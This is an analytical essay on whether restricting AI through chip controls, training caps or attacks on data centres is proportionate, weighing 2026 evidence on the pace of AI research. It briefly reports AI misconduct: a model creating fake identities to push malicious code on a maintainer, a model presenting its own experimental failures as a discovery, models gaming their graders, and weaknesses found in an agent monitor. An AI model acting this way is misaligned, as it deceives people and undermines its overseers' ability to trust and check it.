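# The proportionality of restricting AI development through compute controls and physical action

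## What is being restricted, and what proportionality means

Governments can slow or steer artificial intelligence (AI) by controlling the computing hardware it needs. The United States restricts exports of advanced chips, researchers have drafted an international agreement that would forbid the largest training runs, and some writers argue that states should be ready to sabotage or even bomb a rival's data centre. These measures differ greatly in whom they hurt, so each requires different facts about AI to justify it.

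A chip ban is proportionate only if AI built on those chips would add significantly to a rival's power or to some common danger, the rival cannot get equivalent chips elsewhere, and the ban's benefits exceed the losses of everyone who would have bought, sold or used the chips. A treaty limit on training is proportionate only if models above the limit are dangerous in a way that smaller ones are not, and inspectors could catch a state that cheats. A strike on a data centre is proportionate only if the threat is grave and close enough to justify killing people and risking a war, and destroying the building would remove that threat. It would not if the work moved to another building.

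### Why governments aim at chips

Compute is the computing power used to train and run AI systems. Engineers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations on decimal numbers it took. AI systems are trained and run on AI chips, which are processors built for the calculations AI needs, such as Nvidia's data-centre GPUs (graphics processing units) or Huawei's Ascend line.

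*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) argues at length for targeting compute. AI's other two technical inputs, data and algorithms, are information. Anybody can copy a published algorithm at almost no cost, and governments have a poor record of preventing this. In the 1970s, for example, the United States tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm. Chips are physical objects, so whoever holds them can disconnect them and inspectors can count them. Their speed is also known. Large numbers of chips are hard to hide because they need very large buildings with matching power and cooling.

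These chips also come from only a few firms. Nvidia had more than 90 per cent of the market for data-centre GPU design, according to figures from 2020 to 2023 collected by Sastry and colleagues. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactured most of the world's advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML could build. Those figures are old, but *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a Machine Intelligence Research Institute paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, describes the supply chain as still extremely concentrated. Ownership of the finished chips has become more concentrated. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 per cent of the AI compute in its data at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024.

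Even so, chips are an imprecise target. An inspector who finds a data centre still doesn't know what runs in it. Most data centres also do ordinary computing, and separating out the AI work means asking owners to report how people use their machines, which intrudes on those people's privacy. A general limit on chips would also affect many people who have nothing to do with the most advanced systems. Epoch AI judged in 2026 that most of the world's AI compute probably does not go to the leading developers of frontier models (the most capable models at a given time).

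### Training and inference

Developers train a model by running one very long computation on many chips together. Running the finished model is called inference. Barnett writes that a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs to train but can then run on a cluster of only a few. That small cluster is enough for someone who wants a single copy for a single purpose, while a company with millions of customers still needs huge data centres for inference because it runs a great many copies at once.

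Control over chips is strongest before a model exists. Afterwards the model is a set of files, about one terabyte for the leading open-weight models (those whose files anyone can download and run), and nobody has found a way to prove to a suspicious foreign government that every copy is gone. Training leaves copies on many machines, and thieves can take the files of a model that its developer never released. Barnett concludes that a government worried about catastrophe should prevent the training of dangerous models, because policing their use afterwards would mean watching even small clusters of chips. Sastry and colleagues reach a similar view for the same reason. They expect any regime to include rules on use, but think those rules alone would not protect against the worst risks.

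A limit on training is hard to judge because it has to rest on a forecast about a model that nobody has built. A government that waits until a finished model has proved dangerous will have better evidence, but the limit will be much less effective. Its effectiveness also declines regardless of when the government acts, because better methods reduce the compute needed for a given capability.

### The measures in order of severity

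| Measure | What the government does | Who bears the main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting and monitoring | Makes developers and cloud companies declare large training runs, chip holdings and dangerous capabilities | Developers, through paperwork and some loss of secrecy |
| Export control | Forbids sending chips or chipmaking machines abroad without a licence | Foreign buyers and domestic sellers |
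| Moratorium | Bans an activity for a time, such as building data centres or training larger models | Builders, developers and their future customers |
| Treaty cap | Agrees with other states to ban training above a set amount of compute, and lets inspectors check | Developers and researchers in every member state |
| Covert sabotage | Secretly damages a rival's chips, software or power supply | The owners, and anyone who relies on the facility |
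| Open attack | Destroys a data centre by military force | People in and near the building, and both countries if war follows |

The order depends on how many people lose something, whether they or their governments agreed to the restriction, whether the government can undo it, and whether anyone may die. The mildest and most severe restrictions are easy to place, but the order of those in between is debatable. For example, a treaty cap affects many more people than an export control, but the states under the treaty have accepted it, while an export control falls on foreigners who had no say.

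The cap Barnett describes is still a heavy measure. States would gather every cluster of AI chips above a certain size into monitored data centres, track the production of new chips, and restrict research that makes training more efficient, because it would undermine the limit. People could keep using existing models. Barnett also thinks such a regime needs credible deterrence, which in extreme cases might include military force against a state that breaks the rules. A government that signs a treaty cap may therefore be committing itself, under some conditions, to the most violent measure on the scale, and an assessment of the treaty's harms has to include some probability of military force.

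### The four questions

Courts have a procedure for deciding when a restriction goes too far. Stone Sweet and Mathews (2008), in *Proportionality Balancing and Global Constitutionalism*, trace it from German law to Canada, South Africa, Israel, the European Union and the World Trade Organization. By the end of the 1990s, they find, virtually every effective system of constitutional justice had taken it up, with the United States a partial exception. Once someone has shown that a government measure infringes a right, the judge works through four questions:

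1. Is the aim legitimate, and important enough to justify limiting a right?
2. Does the measure serve the aim? A rational connection is enough here.
3. Would a milder measure do?
4. Do the benefits outweigh the costs to the people affected?

A measure must pass all four tests. The European Union's courts usually drop the question about the aim and focus on means and ends. In *The Queen/Ministry of Agriculture, Fisheries and Food, ex parte FEDESA and Others* (1990), a case about hormones in livestock farming, the European Court of Justice held that a ban on an economic activity must be appropriate and necessary, that lawmakers with several appropriate options must choose the least onerous, and that the disadvantages must not be disproportionate to the aims.

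The dispute summarized in Quimbee's *Chocolate Candy Case*, a brief for law students, shows how the questions work. A German statute of 1975 banned the sale of foods that shoppers might confuse with chocolate. An association that fought unfair competition invoked it against a company that sold Easter and Christmas sweets made of chocolate-coated puffed rice. Protecting shoppers from deception is a legitimate aim, and the ban serves it by keeping confusing products off the market. But a label reading "puffed rice" would tell shoppers what they were buying and let the company keep selling. The ban is therefore unnecessary, and the inquiry could stop there. If some shoppers never read labels, however, only a ban would protect them all. The last question would then matter, and sparing a few buyers disappointment would have to outweigh the company's loss of trade.

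The UK Human Rights Blog's *An ABC on proportionality* (2013) quotes the version of the test given by Lord Reed, a judge of the UK Supreme Court, who would count a milder measure only if it works "without unacceptably compromising the achievement of the objective". Without that condition almost no measure would pass, because a critic can nearly always think of a slightly milder one. On the last question, Lord Reed gives weight to the aim only to the extent that the measure will contribute to achieving it. This is probably the most important clause for AI, because even if AI threatens millions of lives, that is a poor argument for a measure that barely reduces the threat.

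British judges have applied the test to a restriction meant to stop the spread of weapons. In 2009 the Treasury ordered the whole financial sector to stop dealing with Bank Mellat, an Iranian bank, over alleged links to Iran's nuclear programme. The UK Supreme Court struck the order down by five votes to four in *Bank Mellat v Her Majesty's Treasury (No 2)* (2013). The majority accepted the aim of hindering a nuclear weapons programme, but objected that the risk came with banking in general, that comparable banks posed the same risk, and that the Treasury had not justified singling out this one. The minority thought that the Treasury deserved wide latitude and had good reasons for leaving other Iranian banks alone. The nine judges applied the same test to the same facts and split almost evenly, which supports Stone Sweet and Mathews's remark that the procedure does not in itself produce outcomes.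 The procedure is useful because it shows where people disagree.

### Using the test outside a courtroom

American export law does not formally apply this test, but the *Statement of policy* in the U.S. Code, which Congress passed in 2018, resembles it in part. Officials are to use export controls only after fully considering the effect on the American economy, and "only to the extent necessary" to restrict exports that would add significantly to another country's military potential and harm US national security, or to serve foreign policy. This is a kind of necessity test that also requires officials to consider economic costs, though only those to the American economy. Another section of the U.S. Code exempts most export-control decisions from the ordinary rules under which courts review the acts of government agencies.

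For chip controls, proportionality is a method of analysis, so a measure that fails it may still be lawful. Attacks on data centres must meet the conditions set by the law on the use of force and the law of armed conflict, even if a general weighing of benefits and harms favours an attack.

Whoever does the analysis must then make two choices that judges make routinely. The first is whose losses count. An export control looks much less harmful if the loss to a foreign hospital or university is ignored, and there seems to be little reason for an ethical assessment to ignore it, even if a trade official may. The second is how strong the evidence must be. Courts scrutinize some restrictions more closely than others, and UK Human Rights Blog notes that in public-health cases even rather unconvincing evidence may be enough to support a ban. An air strike should likewise require stronger evidence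 than a reporting form.

### Three aims that people run together

Whether the aim is legitimate has no single answer for AI, because advocates of restriction have at least three aims. The first is national advantage, meaning a lead over rivals in military or economic strength. The second is to prevent misuse, such as the use of a model to design a pathogen or a sophisticated computer virus. The third is to prevent loss of control, in which an AI system pursues goals that nobody intended and people cannot stop it. The export statute's language about other countries' military potential concerns national advantage. Sastry and colleagues discuss misuse and loss of control together as reasons to regulate the development of models as well as their use.

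An export control that keeps the best chips from one rival country can serve national advantage if it slows that country down, and the question is then whether the delay justifies the harms of the control. It does much less against misuse. A criminal group that has downloaded an open-weight model may need only a few GPUs, so the control helps mainly by delaying models that developers in the rival country would otherwise have released. It may do nothing to prevent loss of control over AI, because companies in the exporting country continue to train larger models. Barnett argues that a catastrophically dangerous system is a global threat wherever it is built.

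A treaty cap reverses these verdicts. It binds the leading country as well as its rivals, which is necessary to prevent loss of control. A government that cares only about staying ahead would bear the cap's burdens and also lose its lead. Such a government could reasonably call the cap disproportionate, even if another government with the same evidence about AI called it justified.

It is a mistake to defend a restriction by citing the seriousness of one aim and evidence that the restriction serves another. For example, a minister who cites the risk of human extinction to support a control that mostly protects a commercial lead has shown that the danger matters but has not addressed whether the control reduces it.

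Each aim also depends on different facts about AI. For advantage, AI only has to be useful to an army or an economy. For misuse, models have to give a malicious person substantial help beyond what that person could get without them. Loss of control requires the most. Systems would have to be able to act for long periods without people, or do the research that leads to more powerful successors, and their goals would have to have gone wrong in a way their developers failed to catch.

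## What current AI systems can do, and how the evidence is read

The most detailed evidence on whether AI can do the research that leads to more powerful AI comes from inside Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. In August 2026 Anthropic gave METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit that tests AI models, access to its records. METR published its findings on 5 November as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The findings matter for every restriction on compute, because AI that speeds up its own development leaves governments less time to act.

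### A doubling of pace at Anthropic

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Well-specified tasks are those that a program or another model can grade. METR called the estimate highly uncertain and would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. It interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and reviewed internal data on training compute, headcount, AI use and scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems. The work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people eleven weeks.

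The calculation uses an index that combines scores from many benchmarks into one scale. On Anthropic's version of the index, scores since October 2025 have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate depends a good deal on method, and ranged from 1.1, which is almost no acceleration, to 2.9 when METR varied its analysis. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate was 1.4. To explain this lower figure, METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the recent rise, or that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

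Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, grants that anyone who plots only the released models can see a steady pace with a single jump at Anthropic's Mythos. The acceleration appears once the plot includes Anthropic's unreleased models, so outsiders would have struggled to see it.

METR guesses that AI itself accounts for perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it, although steady growth in compute could still explain much of the underlying progress. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), a forecast from the AI Futures Project, converts METR's figures into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI alone. That is close to 80 per cent of a doubling on a logarithmic scale (2^0.8, or 1.74). The same calculation gives about 1.2 if the overall speed-up is 1.3, and about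 2.4 if it is 3.

Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public, and it redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Its stated aim was to avoid helping other developers. The redacted material includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress (improvements in method that reduce the compute needed for a given capability), and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, a point Lorica (2026) stresses in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, but outsiders cannot check how METR reached that view.

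Mowshowitz reads METR as hinting that the redacted evidence makes a stronger case than the published evidence. METR's own wording is more guarded. It says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were unsure about it. Anthropic's incentives don't settle the matter either. A company about to sell shares gains from looking fast, but Anthropic's public statements had leaned the other way. In August it told the public that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the same report put the central estimate just below a twofold speedup and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's own indicators.

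METR is not entirely disinterested. It acknowledges that it could lose access to companies if it criticizes redactions, and one team member received and declined a job offer from Anthropic. But according to Mowshowitz, METR's staff had not expected substantial acceleration, and a result that went against their expectations is some reason to trust it.

Doubling the pace of research still falls well short of AI running it. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, quote METR's view that AI cannot yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training a model, though Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life". In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's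 mid-July models was low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold. In May 2026, METR had accepted that the risk from an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, was very low. But it objected that Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility of a large acceleration before full automation, which became METR's main finding six months later.

### Why the tests are running out

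METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of software task that a model completes successfully half the time. A task's length is the time a human expert needs to do it. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) writes that the longest horizon in January 2026 was about five hours, and her median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours. Within weeks, METR estimated that Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours. The confidence interval was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR's test had few very long tasks and METR had often guessed, rather than measured, how long people would take to do them.

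METR found the next model even harder to measure. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports that in March METR estimated the time horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. By June 2026, when METR ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, it could no longer put an upper limit on the model's ability from the tests alone. As its own tests became less informative, METR came to depend more on the company it was evaluating. It states that its September assessment of Mythos 5.1 rested mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview.

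Even good time-horizon figures are easy to misread, because a straight line on METR's plot does not mean that each tenfold increase required the same improvement. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for an AI barely rises between two-minute and thirty-minute tasks, then climbs steadily. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

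METR's revised task suite, published on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) summarizes METR's finding that some abilities are still growing exponentially, but models remain weaker at judgement than at coding. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The likely reason is that developers train models with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. This works well in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, but badly where success is vague or takes months to appear.

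These judgement tasks are slow and expensive because a skilled person has to mark every answer. Experiments on human productivity can suffer from biased samples. METR's trials let each developer use AI on a randomly chosen set of tasks and forbade it on the rest. In February 2026, METR reported that it was probably losing the keenest AI users from its sample, because they expected AI to help so much that they avoided work without it. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably made this worse.

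METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (30 November 2026) gave every participant AI but randomly assigned which model they used. Participants had eight hours of active working time to speed up a fine-tuning script, a program that further trains an existing model. Those with the newer Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level that those with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, making them 1.8 times as fast. This figure compares one AI model with another, so it doesn't measure the gain over working without AI. The study was also a pilot on a single task with an easily measured goal, the kind of task on which models do best.

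Other estimates in this literature are also near two but measure different things. In a METR survey of 349 technical workers, the median reported gain in the value of their work was between 1.4 and 2 times, though METR doubts that the gain is so large. Anthropic stated that its staff merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024, and from this the METR researcher Kwa (2026) inferred that each researcher's effective output had more than doubled. He assumed that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be, which is doubtful if AI writes longer programs, and some of his colleagues disagree with him. Both estimates concern people's output, and a laboratory whose researchers work twice as fast does not necessarily progress twice as fast, because they still have to wait for experiments that need compute. Only METR's assessment of Anthropic concerns the pace of progress itself, so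 its factor of two is by far the most significant.

Four days after that assessment, METR (2026) released its judgement of Claude Mythos 5.2. METR was uncertain, but thought the model unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research and development. It also found the model a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks that a computer can check, mainly because of its performance in a contest based on training a small language model quickly. METR had formed these views by 23 September, before finishing its own assessment, and Anthropic could review and edit the text. The views are compatible with the later finding, since AI can double the pace of research long before it can do all of the work.

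### Office work, theorems and software flaws

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a test of AI models on tasks that the research group Epoch AI does regularly, such as planning projects and designing graphics. Epoch marked the models by the standards it applies to employees, and a score of 100 per cent would mean that it could hand the task over. The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, met 65 per cent of the criteria on average. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22 per cent of runs produced no answer, then reported those failures as an important discovery about the models it was testing. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models in a later round, including the newer Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, met the employee standard.

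Hong and colleagues point out that a score of 65 per cent does not mean models are 65 per cent of the way to replacing the staff, because the remaining criteria may be the hardest. The test also understates what models can do. Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try, and now partly automates that step. If evaluators remove each task once a model masters it, the remaining tasks will always show AI failing. The share of the original tasks that Epoch has handed over to AI would be a better guide to automation than the average score.

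AI has solved mathematical problems that people had not. Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI posted the manuscripts on 6 October, with solutions or progress on 372 of the problems. It withdrew the three the next day because of a sign error. Later that month, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI published the argument in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026), along with a version in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with AI, followed in November.

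These results show that models can do more than rearrange what people already know, but they are weaker evidence that AI can run a research programme. A mathematical conjecture is precisely stated and a computer can verify the proof, so researchers can easily discard a model's many failures and keep its successes. OpenAI's model made progress on roughly one problem in eleven. That rate is extraordinary for open problems in mathematics, but it would be useless in work where nobody can tell which results are good.

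Security flaws are also easy to check, since an attack either works or doesn't, and the ability to find them bears directly on misuse. *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (Clubic, 2026) reports that more than 100,000 software vulnerabilities had been recorded by mid-November, over twice the total for all of 2025. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. The share that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4 per cent, so the number of exploited flaws has roughly doubled too.

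People who want to fix software use the same ability, but they have trouble fixing flaws as fast as AI finds them. Anthropic keeps a public list of flaws that its models have found. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026) reports that VulnCheck counted 217 marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers. Finding a flaw now takes little effort, but testing a repair and persuading everyone to install it still take people and time.

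### Automated research and loss of control within a few years

Paul Christiano, who helped pioneer training AI from human feedback, told an audience in Toronto in November 2026 that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" (*'Sock puppets'*, Forbes Australia, 2026). He worries that training rewards models for high scores instead of for helping people, and that they are learning to game the grading. Barnett's case for limiting training rests on a similar expectation that dangerous systems may arrive soon.

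The strongest argument for a short timescale combines METR's finding with a feedback loop. AI already speeds up AI research, the faster research produces better models, and those models speed it up further. Lifland and colleagues estimated when a company would choose AI with no human researchers over the world's best researchers with no AI. Projecting recent progress in a straight line gives the second half of 2027, projecting Anthropic's figures on automated tasks gives late 2027, and using workers' own reports of their productivity gives mid-2028. All the forecasters in the group now expect it in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. They give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

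The methods are only partly independent. METR's report was the largest single influence on the forecast, and several of the projections use data from Anthropic, so an error in either would move many of the dates together. The stronger evidence for the forecast is that recent predictions have been too slow. Less than three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive model gave under a 4 per cent chance that AI would by now be making progress at least 1.7 times faster. Cotra's January forecast looked too cautious within weeks. Mowshowitz notes that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. If well-informed people keep underestimating the pace, their present estimates may also be too slow.

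Fast research is dangerous only if the resulting systems have bad goals and people fail to stop them. Tests provide some evidence on both points. Anthropic disclosed that Mythos 5, during a trial by the UK AI Security Institute, created fake identities to press a real software maintainer into accepting malicious code. Bot Mutiny, which reported the disclosure, adds that the institute had found no evidence of actual harm. METR and the research group Redwood Research spent three weeks probing the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents and found vulnerabilities. OpenAI says it has patched those that affected its working systems. If AI agents come to do most of a laboratory's research, such monitoring will be one of the few ways people can notice that something has gone wrong.

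The biggest gap in this argument is that there is little evidence about models' judgement. Choosing which experiment to run is a large part of research, and it resembles the tasks on which METR and Epoch found models weak. Christiano's supporters can reply that quantity may make up for this weakness. A laboratory that can test a thousand mediocre ideas may not need good judgement, provided that the experiments are cheap and their results are clear.

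### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out the main alternative in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI with electricity, which changed the economy enormously but over decades, because factory owners had to redesign their buildings and working methods before they benefited much from electric motors. They argue that a new method first has to become a useful product, and then people and organisations have to adopt it and change how they work. In their view, each stage limits the pace of change, especially where mistakes are dangerous, as in medicine, because regulators and managers there demand proof that a system is reliable.

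Narayanan and Kapoor's argument does not require AI to be weak. They can accept every theorem AI proved in autumn 2026 and still deny that theorems predict what happens in a hospital. Epoch's results fit their view well. A report that meets 65 per cent of the criteria still needs a person to find and correct the rest, so the employer may save little until the score is close to 100. The backlog of unrepaired software flaws also fits, because human organisation is now what slows repairs. According to Newsroom America, Kapoor told MIT Technology Review that he was not surprised to see models fall short on METR's open-ended tasks.

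They also distinguish intelligence from power. A system that reasons better than any person can still affect the world only through the money, machines and permissions that people give it, and people can limit these in many ways without solving the problem of the system's goals. They expect human work to shift increasingly towards directing and supervising AI. They therefore prefer resilience, society's ability to withstand harm whatever its source, to restrictions on who may develop AI.

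Anthropic itself is the hardest case for this account, because the slow steps that Narayanan and Kapoor describe hardly exist in an AI laboratory. The company builds the tool, its staff know how to use it, and no regulator has to approve an experiment. If adoption is fastest in the one industry that produces better AI, slow adoption in hospitals may offer little protection. Criminals also don't need a safety committee's approval to use AI. The essay answers that progress in AI eventually depends on feedback from real use, which can't be collected faster than events happen in the outside world. That is plausible for a model that gives medical advice, but less so for one that writes code or designs training methods, because most of its feedback comes from a computer.

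### Automation without a clear forecast

In August 2026, the policy researchers Tim Fist and Saif Khan, who fit neither camp, found the automation of AI research well supported but its consequences unclear. METR's assessment, published three months later, strengthens both conclusions. It supplied the best evidence so far that AI speeds up research, but METR gave a range of 1.3 to 3 for the speedup and warned that the link between benchmark scores and wider ability is uncertain.

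Whether Anthropic's speed-up compounds matters far more than whether today's figure is 1.7 or 2. If the company's pace stays at twice the old rate for three years, it will make six years' worth of progress at that old rate. If the pace doubles each year, to 2, 4 and then 8 times the old rate, it will make fourteen years' worth. The speed-up compounds only if better models add research effort faster than the remaining improvements become harder to find. Among the methods in Lifland and colleagues' forecast is a simple model by the researcher Tom Davidson, which predicts superintelligence (AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks) in about a year, but only on the assumption that software improvements alone can keep the process going. Most of the dispute is about that assumption, and Anthropic redacted the details on bottlenecks that might help to test it.

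On this view, an honest forecast has a very wide range. It gives a government little to act on, because it is compatible with both an emergency and a long period of ordinary regulation. Officials can still use it to decide which facts to collect.

### Present ability, future pace and the step to harm

People now disagree less about what current models can do than the tone of the debate suggests. Models are excellent at tasks where a computer can check the answer, and unreliable at open-ended work. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, defines artificial general intelligence as AI that matches most human experts at most intellectual tasks one can do on a computer. He judges that Fable 5.2 is "almost" there, with gaps that are becoming harder to describe, and people on any side of the debate could accept that. They still dispute how much of Anthropic's acceleration is due to AI, and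 whether models' weakness in judgement is a final hurdle or a long-term limitation. The least contested fact that might justify a restriction is that models help people find software flaws, which supports concern about misuse more directly than concern about loss of control.

Lifland and colleagues disagree with Fist and Khan about the future pace. The forecasters have given dates, so their forecasts can be refuted. If METR repeated its assessment in autumn 2027 and found the pace still near two, the speed-up would not be compounding, and the case for automated research within a few years would be much weaker. The case would also weaken if results on judgement tasks stayed flat over the same year, or if every leading laboratory still relied on people to choose its research directions at the end of 2028.

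Fist and Khan's position is harder to refute because they claim less. Part of it would be wrong if the redacted data showed that Anthropic's acceleration came mainly from better management or new staff. The rest would be wrong if the consequences became predictable. This could happen if several laboratories reported the same relation between the share of research they had automated and the speed of their progress, and the relation held for a year or two.

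Christiano differs most from Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* on whether more capable AI will cause harm. All three could agree that a laboratory will automate its research in 2028 and still disagree about what follows. Narayanan and Kapoor would have to reconsider if hospitals, banks or armies quickly let AI make serious decisions without human checks, if the share of software flaws that attackers exploit rose far above 1.4 per cent, or if a system outside any test obtained money or computers for itself and kept them. Christiano would have less reason for his fear if far more capable models stopped gaming their graders, under tests good enough to catch them.

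Some of this evidence already exists. Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic's records. The unredacted assessment would help most with the dispute over pace, because a company's internal data can show how quickly its models are improving. It would help much less with the dispute over harm, because such data can't show how attackers and institutions will use the models, or how a more capable system will behave once people can no longer check its work.

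## How far limiting compute limits capability

Every compute control is based on the assumption that an actor with less compute will have less capable AI. This is broadly true at any one moment but much less reliable over several years, because the compute required for a given capability keeps falling and people can obtain a capable model without training one.

### What compute contributes

Training larger models on more data generally makes them more capable. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) found that this scaling had contributed more to progress over the previous decade than better methods had.

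Better methods increase what each operation achieves. Researchers often account for this with effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency. A developer whose methods have become ten times as efficient can do with 10^24 FLOP what used to take 10^25. The gain can come from better training data as well as better algorithms. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3, released five years earlier, but does substantially better on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Anson Ho takes this comparison to imply that efficiency grew by a factor of 2 to 5 per year.

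Some capability comes from compute used at inference, after training, because reasoning models answer hard questions better when they run for longer. Inference compute also determines how many copies of a model can work at once, which matters more to an army than to a criminal who needs only one. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a controlled test in which GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, used security fixes that had not yet reached users to build working attacks on six versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each.

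### Why estimates of algorithmic progress differ

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. The lower estimate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, who studied models from 2012 to 2023 and counted only pre-training, the first stage, in which a model learns from a large body of text. The higher estimate comes from Aaron Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (MIRI, 2025), which covers models from 2023 to 2025 and includes post-training, the later stages that teach a model to follow instructions and reason.

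Scher was also measuring something more specific, which he calls catch-up. For each of several scores on a capability index, he found the models that had reached it with less compute than any before them, and calculated how fast that minimum was falling. Catch-up is the right quantity for judging how long a restriction will hold. It does not measure how much the most advanced models would improve if their developers had better methods but no extra compute.

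The figure of 60 is a weighted average over nine capability levels, and it depends heavily on one level at which the required compute appears to fall 30,000-fold a year. Without that level, and with Scher's other weights unchanged, the average is about 25. His median is 16. A critic in the comments on Scher's post argued that the result depended on two inefficient models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, that later developers could easily beat. When Scher removed both, the average fell to 44 and the median stayed the same, and the critic withdrew the objection. The critic still thought the method overestimated catch-up, partly because developers increasingly tune their models to the tests, but agreed that 3 was too low.

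Even with similar data, estimates vary considerably with the method. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) estimated a 6-fold yearly fall using their main statistical model and about 10-fold by comparing models directly, with individual comparisons ranging from 2 to 400. Ho reports a serious criticism of one of his own papers, which assumed that all laboratories have equally good methods at any given time. Without that assumption, the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower. His best guess is now a 10-fold fall each year, with an 80 per cent interval of 2 to 50. Scher's is 20-fold, with an interval of 2 to 200. A figure near 10 therefore seems more defensible than either end of Barnett's range, though it could easily be wrong by a factor of several.

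One reason to think that a strict compute limit would slow algorithmic progress is that some efficiency gains depend on someone having already trained a larger model. DistilBERT, an early small language model, kept 97 per cent of the capability of the model it learned from while using 3 per cent of the compute. Estimates of algorithmic progress usually count only the smaller model's compute. If a cap stopped everyone from training the larger model, this shortcut would disappear for capabilities that no model yet has, whereas an export control on one country would leave it available.

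Some algorithmic improvements work much better at large scale. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) could account for less than a 100-fold efficiency gain at small scales, against an estimated 22,000-fold gain overall between 2012 and 2023. They attribute most of the total to developers replacing an older design, the LSTM, with the Transformer, and later training models on more data relative to their size (the "Chinchilla" rule). The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM was about 6-fold at 10^15 FLOP but 26-fold at 3 × 10^16. A developer limited to low levels of compute would miss much of the gain from such improvements. However, their largest experiments used about 10^18 FLOP and they extrapolated to 10^23, so the result is suggestive at best for the scales that governments care about.

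### How quickly a fixed ceiling erodes

Suppose the compute needed for a capability falls by a factor of *r* each year. An actor limited to a fraction *f* of the amount first needed will reach the capability after log(1/*f*) / log(*r*) years.

| Yearly fall in required compute | Wait with a tenth of the original compute | Wait with a hundredth |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
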